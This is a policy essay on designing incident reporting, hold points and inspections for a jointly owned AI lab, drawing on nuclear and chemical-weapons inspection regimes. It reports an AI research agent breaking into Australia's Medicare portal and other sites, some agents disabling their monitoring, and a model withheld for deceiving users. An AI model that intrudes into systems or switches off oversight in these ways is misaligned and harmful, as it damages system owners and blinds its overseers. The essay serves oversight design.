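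A theft of model weights may be noticed too late, because the thief has what they need once the transfer finishes, possibly months before anyone detects it. The lab can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data may leave its network. For example, two terabytes of weights would take about 56 hours to leave through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second. An automatic system could cut the connection in that time, but a complaint and a vote would take longer. After the weights have been copied, the lab can still fix the vulnerability and warn other governments.

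A faulty product that runs on the lab's own machines is much easier to deal with, because the lab can withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. The harm becomes irreversible at a different time for each victim. If a chatbot seriously harms one user every three days, stopping it on day 67 instead of day 26 means about 14 more victims. A report that gets it stopped on day 67 comes too late for them, but it still protects everyone who would have used the chatbot afterwards.

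### How long the Medicare breach took to surface

Some of these delays can be measured in a real case, using emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct how the government learned that the OpenAI agent had intruded into the Medicare statistics portal.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal instead, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

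The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Noticing the problem therefore took 54 days, reporting it took 29, and confirming it took five. If Services Australia had opened the email at once and confirmed the problem the same day, it would have saved only five of the 88 days.

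Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay of nearly three months and the use of a generic inbox. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its decision to investigate before reporting left Australia unable to check its own systems in the meantime. A jointly owned lab should have to report an incident first and send the details later.

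OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious enough to disclose. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four affected bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI said the activity there didn't meet its criterion for disclosure because it seemed consistent with public access. The institute might have wanted to know that an agent had tried to go beyond that.

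Government agencies can also take a long time to report breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. OpenAI's 29-day gap between documenting the breach and emailing the agency looks fairly short by comparison. A council can't assume that governments will pass on bad news faster than a company does.

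No complaint could have stopped the intrusion, which took about an hour. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. Such monitoring could cut the 54-day delay to minutes, unless an agent switches it off, as two did in the cases OpenAI described in October.

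Quick detection would still have been useful after the event. If OpenAI had noticed within a week that its agents were breaking into other people's systems, it would have known before they broke into Hugging Face in July.

### What starts each legal clock

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for developers to report certain incidents to the state, while the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive sets deadlines for organisations and authorities that receive a report from a worker.

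| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A report to the state, or to a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer knows of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | A report to the state |
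| EU directive, first stage | The organisation or authority receives a report | 7 days | An acknowledgement |
| EU directive, second stage | It acknowledges the report | Normally 3 months | An account to the complainant of what it has done or plans to do |

None of these rules limits how long a developer may take to notice an incident. A deadline that starts at discovery even gives a developer a slight incentive not to look. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. Under a 15-day rule, it would have heard by 27 August.

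The actual laws probably wouldn't have helped Australia. New York's was not yet in force, and both send reports to a state office rather than to a foreign victim. SB 53 also counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the harm is irreversible.

Of the three, only the EU directive sets deadlines for dealing with a worker's report. In the worked example, the office would meet the first deadline by acknowledging the report on day 31. It would then have until about day 122 to reply, two months after the point of no return. These deadlines make sense for fraud or pollution that goes on for years, but the lab would need much shorter ones.

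The founding agreement could set two deadlines. The lab would have to review its agents' outside connections within, say, 24 hours, so that it didn't discover problems only through a later search of old records. It would then have a few hours from the first sign of trouble to tell the inspectorate. A single deadline that ran from the event itself would be simpler, but it would punish the lab for missing something it had no reasonable way to see.

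### When everyone can see the smoke

In debates about AI, "fire alarm" has another meaning, largely unrelated to McCubbins and Schwartz's. It comes from "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

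Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw that they looked calm too.

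Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is weak evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke under a door is a better sign. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that AGI would have no equivalent, because each sign of its approach would be open to dispute. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people who wait for an unmistakable signal will do nothing "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

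A late complaint is a different problem from Yudkowsky's case, in which people already have the information and are waiting for permission to act on it. The engineer in the worked example had information that the council lacked, and it reached the council too late to be useful. Faster reporting would fix that, but it would not help if ten ministers all read the reviewers' findings on day 52, privately found them alarming, and waited for somebody else to call for a stop.

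Ministers could make it easier to act by agreeing in advance on what triggers a stop. They might decide, for example, that any model that uses a password without permission is shut down until they vote to restart it. A minister who supports a stop would then be following a rule and wouldn't have to be the first to panic. This works only for dangers that someone anticipated and included in the rules.

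The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic brought warnings about existential risk, and calls to slow AI development, to a wider public. Yet people still disagree about what the incidents mean, and the essay looks for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. Governments can evidently act despite such disagreement, at least once something has gone wrong on their own territory. According to Information Age, Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, and its government has more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

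### The value of waiting

If reports are likely to come too late, the council can require approval before the lab does anything it can't undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of holding off on such actions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley, when nobody yet knows how valuable the area would be if left alone. Waiting has value because the planner can still build later but can't restore the valley after damming it.

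Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner choosing between building and preserving should consider more than the expected benefits of each. If the planner may learn something useful in the meantime, making the irreversible choice now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. This loss counts even for a planner who isn't averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

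Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model's weights has a value of 10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and that the chance that it is dangerous is 20%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. That is better than never publishing, so a council that considered only those two options would publish.

Now suppose that three months of tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. The council would publish only if the model proved safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is 5.2 more than that of publishing now. Publishing now would be the better choice only if the delay removed more than three-quarters of the benefit.

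The result depends on learning something from the tests. If they revealed nothing, or if nobody ran them during the pause, the risk would be the same, and waiting and then publishing would be worth only 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, less than publishing at once.

### Hold points

Hold points apply this reasoning to everyday work. At a hold point, work can't continue until an inspector or the council signs off. US rules on quality assurance at nuclear plants use the term for such inspections. On a building site, an inspector might check the steel reinforcement before the crew pours concrete over it, because checking afterwards would mean breaking the concrete.

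A hold point requires the lab to pause work until someone signs off, so the work stays paused if nobody acts. Without one, the lab carries on unless someone notices a problem, and the work may continue while a complaint is handled.

The obvious places for hold points are before the lab publishes weights and before it gives a model access that would let the model copy itself. In the worked example, a single check before day 0 might not have been enough, because the engineer saw the model misuse a password only after the model was in use. The council should also require a signature each time the model gets significantly wider permissions. Otherwise, the model could reach the dangerous level of access on day 60 through small steps that nobody had to approve.

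Hold points apply only to proposed steps, so they miss lapses such as an overdue security update. They also delay safe work along with dangerous work. If each check takes 28 days and 2% of deployments are dangerous, the lab waits 1,400 days for each dangerous deployment checked. In the earlier example, interim stops caused about 160 days of delay for each danger stopped. It therefore makes sense to reserve hold points for steps where a report would probably arrive too late.

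Companies sometimes stop themselves at such a step. Smalley and Greig report that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users. The decision protected the public from a release, but it came too late to affect the model's training, and OpenAI was free to decide otherwise.

### The case for resilience over prior approval

A serious argument against making a lab wait for permission is that most harms from AI so far could be contained. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and Albanese said there were no broader compromises of Australia's network. The moderator of the German wiki removed the agents' posts as spam. Nobody could undo the deaths linked to Character.AI, but the company could still change its product to protect other children. If future harms are mostly like these, fast detection and repair will prevent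 most of the damage without delaying useful work.

Delay also does harm, though its victims are harder to identify. If a model could help find a treatment, patients may die while the council discusses whether to switch it on, and those deaths are irreversible too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can buy valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. A council that faces blame for accidents but not for missed benefits could easily make the same mistake.

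Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on controlling each model. They call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk and want to make it central. For example, the Medicare portal had a flaw that let an outsider give the server instructions without an account or password. A hold point at OpenAI might have stopped that company's agents from getting in, but repairing the portal stops anyone from using the flaw.

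Suppose five labs contribute equally to the harm from a certain kind of cyberattack. A perfect system of approvals at one lab would prevent at most 20% of that harm. Better software security that halves the damage from any attack would prevent 50%, including damage from labs that never agreed to inspections.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly capabilities improve. If they are right, societies may have more time to notice problems and adapt than a lab's pace of development suggests. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already proposed resilience as the overarching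 approach to catastrophic risks. They warned that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

This is a convincing argument against requiring approval for everything, but it is weaker for the few steps where one mistake could cause more damage than society can absorb. The fact that past harms were containable is little evidence about a model that could do things no earlier model could, and slow adoption doesn't limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. Resilience also takes time to build. If the joint lab is several months ahead of everyone else, it can give hospitals and software makers some of that time by waiting.

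Resilience moves the point of no return later, which leaves more time for the five delays. Suppose the network in the worked example had stronger controls, so that the model couldn't copy itself out until day 80. The slow procedure that ended on day 67 would then have been in time, without an interim stop or a faster vote. A hold point can help build resilience if the council attaches the right condition. For example, before the lab publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, the council could require the lab to give the maintainers of widely used software three months to use the model to find and repair flaws in their code.

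## Dividing the work between inspection and complaints, and testing it

A council that already has a reporting office must decide which dangers justify paying for inspectors as well.

### When extra inspection is worth its cost

Extra inspection is worth paying for when

(added chance of catching the problem in time) × (chance of the problem) × (loss) > cost of the extra inspection

Here "in time" means that the five delays, from noticing to carrying out a stop, end before the point of no return.

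Suppose, with invented figures, that better inspection of the lab's security would cost an extra $80 million a year. Each year there is a 1% chance of an irreversible loss of $50 billion, for example from an attack using stolen weights. Patrols would catch the problem in time in 60% of cases, and alarms in 20%. On average, patrols would prevent 0.40 × 0.01 × $50 billion = $200 million more in losses each year than alarms would, which is two and a half times the extra cost.

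Now suppose the same $80 million would pay for inspecting a public product with a 30% chance each year of a fault that causes a reversible $200 million loss. Users notice such faults, so alarms catch 50% of them in time, while patrols catch 60%. The patrols would save 0.10 × 0.30 × $200 million = $6 million, less than a tenth of their cost. The council would do better to spend some of that money on answering users' complaints faster.

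These calculations compare patrols alone with alarms alone, but a lab would normally keep its alarms after hiring inspectors. If patrols and alarms miss problems independently, together they would catch 68% of the security problems and 80% of the product faults. Adding inspectors would then save $240 million on security problems and $18 million on product faults, which doesn't change either decision.

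The yearly chance of disaster matters much more. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, security inspections save $20 million and cost $80 million. They break even at 0.4%. Nobody knows this number well, and experience won't settle it soon, because a lab would probably go ten years without a disaster either way. The chance of that is 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%.

A council that can't decide between two estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If 1% and 0.1% seem equally likely, the average is 0.55% and inspection saves $110 million, so it is still worth buying. If 0.1% seems three times as likely as 1%, the average is about 0.33% and the saving falls to $65 million, which is too little to justify buying inspection.

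The council may also be able to buy part of the package. Suppose the first $40 million raises the chance of catching a problem from 20% to 50%, and the next $40 million raises it only to 60%. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, the whole package would save $60 million but cost $80 million, while the first half would save $45 million for $40 million. The ten governments would share these savings, so free-riding could still prevent the purchase.

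### How inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme

For decades, nuclear safeguards have combined routine inspections with a procedure for suspected violations. As Dai describes, the IAEA checks the facilities under its safeguards every six months and can ask for a special inspection if it suspects that a government is breaking the rules.

Routine inspections did not reveal Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In November 1991, the British minister Douglas Hogg acknowledged in Parliament that the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites before the Gulf War (Hansard, 1991). The agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of nuclear material, yet Iraq had got around the safeguards. KAS's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that Iraq hid work from the inspectors even at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre they visited.

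Nobody raised an effective alarm either. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated for years about secret activities, but no hard information was available. Governments held what little other information existed, and after the war they gave edited versions of it to the IAEA team searching Iraq.

More careful checks of the same declared buildings would probably not have helped much. In the security example, if half of the dangerous work happens where inspectors can't go, their chance of catching it falls from 60% to 30%. That is only 10 points better than alarms, so the saving falls to $50 million and the inspections no longer pay for themselves. A jointly owned lab could hide work by renting computers from a cloud company or using a member government's data centre. Inspectors should therefore have the right to follow the lab's staff, spending and model weights to any site.

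### The special inspection that North Korea refused

The IAEA did better in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it all came from a single operation in 1990. Fischer (1997) describes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* how the agency's analysis pointed to several operations, and so to more plutonium than North Korea had declared. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. A safeguards practitioner quoted by PNNL, a US national laboratory, recalls that North Korea had not realised how much the agency's technical methods had improved because of Iraq.

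The American satellite images of two suspected waste stores then showed the inspectors where to look for an answer. North Korea had planted trees to help hide the buildings. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's board backed him within four days. When North Korea refused, the board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which in May "invited" it to comply.

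A year later North Korea hurriedly unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that made it almost impossible to work out how much plutonium it had produced. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the known plants but delayed access to the waste stores by at least five years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Inspectors and intelligence agencies found the problem together, but neither could make North Korea open the buildings. The member governments could cut off a lab's money, but they might also be unable to force access if the host country locked the inspectors out. The founding agreement should therefore make a refused inspection grounds for an immediate stop, so that the lab can't gain time by arguing about access.

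*The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Asculai, 2002) attributes the next reform, the Additional Protocol of May 1997, largely to the facilities that inspectors had missed in Iraq. The protocol requires governments that adopt it to provide more information and gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice. Adoption is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline. The owners of a new lab could make similar access compulsory from the start.

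### The inspection that no government has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member government can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The government needs only a concern about a possible violation and doesn't have to reveal its sources. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on an expert workshop that worked through the procedure. The treaty organisation's 41-member executive council can block an inspection if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Otherwise the inspectors get up to 84 hours at the site.

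The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW planned 200 routine inspections of the chemical industry for 2025 alone, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

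By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching air strikes. The threat of such inspections may have deterred some violations, but that can't explain why governments that believed a violation had occurred did not request an inspection.

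One reason is fear of retaliation, since the accused government can demand an inspection in return. Another is that inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look, and governments don't want to expose their sources. The search may also find nothing. The inspected government can delay access inside the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, and the inspectors have no right to search private cars leaving the site.

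Disuse also makes the first request harder. The workshop participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. But after five years without any, nobody could present them as a normal part of the system, so requesting one had become a grave accusation.

Governments also have gentler options. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the treaty leaves governments to weigh the political consequences of using its formal procedures against those of handling a concern informally. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine and several other countries without a challenge inspection.

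The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves, so little happens unless governments act. In February 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wanted tougher action, complained that members had not started a formal investigation of Russia, which five European governments had accused of using chemical weapons. In March those governments asked Russia for clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

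The fear of finding nothing can stop a government from requesting an inspection. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gains 10 if inspectors confirm its suspicion, loses 5 if they find nothing, and loses 2 to retaliation either way. With a 30% chance of confirmation, a request leaves it 2.5 worse off on average. If unsuccessful inspections were routine and it lost only 1 when inspectors found nothing, a request would leave it 0.3 better off on average.

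The lab's council could make such inspections routine by requiring each of the ten governments to choose one every year. Choosing would no longer be an accusation, because every government would have to do it. A government with a suspicion could use its turn without explaining why, and one without could pick a site at random.

### How complaints and inspections help each other

Complaints narrow the inspectors' search. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 20 were dangerous, and 12 of the 61 alarms were real. Inspectors who recognise a danger 60% of the time would find, on average, about seven dangerous decisions by checking the 61 alarms, but fewer than one by checking 61 decisions at random.

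Inspectors who only followed up alarms would never examine the eight dangerous decisions that nobody reported. Suppose they can make another 39 checks. If they spread these across the 939 decisions without an alarm, they would find about 0.2 of the eight on average. But if the eight all lie among 100 decisions about security and testing, they would find about two by making all 39 checks there. Inspectors should therefore look into every urgent complaint and spend most of their remaining time on the four kinds of decision that outsiders rarely see. They should still make a few random checks everywhere, in case the council is wrong about where the hidden dangers are.

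Inspectors also encourage complaints, because each report they confirm shows other employees that reporting achieves something.

An inspection can also turn up something that only an employee can explain. If the compute logs show a week of unexplained work on a thousand machines, inspectors can ask the staff what it was for. An employee who never thought the work was dangerous may then mention that a manager told the team not to list it.

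### Timing a staged complaint

The council can estimate how often its inspectors and complaints channel would catch a problem in time, though it can't measure the yearly chance of a disaster. One way is to stage a complaint. The outside judge who reviews the inspectorate's work would ask an employee to report an invented danger, backed by realistic records. The judge would not warn the director, the inspectors or the ministers.

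The judge's staff would then record when the duty officer read the report, when inspectors secured the records, when someone ordered a stop and when the machines stopped. The drill should involve a small experiment, because halting a large training run would be expensive. Some drills should start at night or on a holiday, when an urgent message could go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

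The council should compare the total response time with how long that particular danger takes to become irreversible. A nine-day response is quick enough if a model needs 60 days to gain dangerous access, but far too slow if a thief can copy the weights in 56 hours.

International inspectors already practise for emergencies. In May 2025, 13 OPCW inspectors trained for challenge inspections in Slovakia with real chemical agents. IDSA (2025), a digest from an Indian research institute, describes a 2022 UN field exercise in Berlin that simulated an investigation of a suspected plague attack.

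Tucker's workshop report describes problems that such exercises exposed. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. At a chemical plant, the trial coincided with a shift change, and dozens of vehicles left, too many for the team to inspect. In a British trial, the hosts confined an overeager observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding information.

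Those trials used teams of about ten. A large site might need many more inspectors, so the trials didn't test whether the OPCW could move and organise a full team. The OPCW also can't be sure of getting a full team into every country quickly. By the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not reported which radio frequencies were available to inspectors. A lab should run at least one full-scale drill, including a council vote, before its first large training run.

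Passing a few drills is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. Drills can also do harm if staff start to assume that a real report is another test. Only the judge and the employee who makes the report should know that it is a drill, and the judge should tell the others only after the stop.

### Planting a fault for inspectors to find

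A staged complaint tests what happens after someone reports a problem. To find out whether inspectors would notice a problem on their own, the judge could have a small team plant harmless faults at the lab. The team might remove a week from a copy of a testing schedule, run an undeclared computing job, or give an unauthorised account access to a dummy file that looks like model weights. The judge would keep a list of the faults and have the team remove any that nobody found.

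The OPCW similarly tests the laboratories that analyse its samples. Trapp explains that these laboratories must regularly pass official proficiency tests. The OPCW's own laboratory also recodes the real samples and prepares control samples to send with them, which makes it harder for an analyst to guess the expected answer.

If the lab's inspectors found 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated success rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Even a rough estimate can be enough to decide whether inspections are worth their cost. In the security example, at a yearly risk of 1%, inspectors who caught only 39% of problems would still save about $95 million, more than their cost of $80 million. The judge can also use the planted faults to test the complaints channel, by recording whether an employee reports each one before an inspector finds it.

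Planted faults can make inspectors look better than they are, because the test's planners choose problems they can imagine and places they can reach. A test confined to declared buildings in Iraq might have given the IAEA's inspectors an excellent score. Planners should therefore place some of the faults at contractors' sites, on rented computers and in systems that inspectors don't normally check.

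### Counting reports, findings and disagreements

Every year the inspectorate should send all ten governments a summary of how many reports it received, what it found, and how long each step took. It should count the problems that inspectors found themselves separately from those that a complaint led them to. It should also list each disagreement between the inspectors, the reviewers and the director, and what the council did about it.

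The overlap between employee reports and inspections can help estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose random inspections find 12 problems in a year, employees report 10, and four problems are on both lists. Employees reported a third of the problems that inspectors found. If they also reported a third of all problems, there were about 30 in total. The two lists contain 18 different problems, so about 12 went undetected.

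This method works only if the inspections did not result from the complaints. Otherwise the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Some problems may also be invisible to both inspectors and employees, so the true number could well be higher than 30.

The council shouldn't set a target for the number of reports. A director who has to reduce the number can discourage complaints, and an inspectorate that has to increase it can report one problem as five.

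### Results that should worry a member government

Some results should prompt a member government to demand changes even if the lab has had no accidents.

| Result | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| A drill ends after the earliest plausible point of no return | The power to stop work lies with people who act too slowly, or the step needs a hold point |
| Drills succeed only when one particular person is on duty | The lab has no real substitute for that person |
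| Inspectors find a falling share of planted faults | They have lost specialists, access or curiosity |
| Inspectors never disagree with the director | They may be relying on the director's account |
| Inspectors from one country always side with its government | They may be taking instructions from home |
| Inspectors often wait for records or for entry to a site | Somebody may be using the delay to hide evidence |

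One bad result in a drill may be chance, so the council should repeat the drill within weeks. A refused inspection is more serious and needs an immediate response, because evidence may disappear while governments argue. A government should also worry if inspectors report good results but can't enter one of the lab's sites, because those results don't cover the work done there.

A high number of complaints could mean that the lab is becoming more dangerous or that employees trust the reporting office more. If the share of complaints that inspectors confirm stays about the same while random inspections find fewer unreported problems, growing trust is the likelier explanation. If random inspections also find more problems, the lab is probably becoming more dangerous.

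Governments should also watch whether the other members pay on time, because a lab's inspectorate could pass every drill and still lack the money to send inspectors a few months later. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The organisation may have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.
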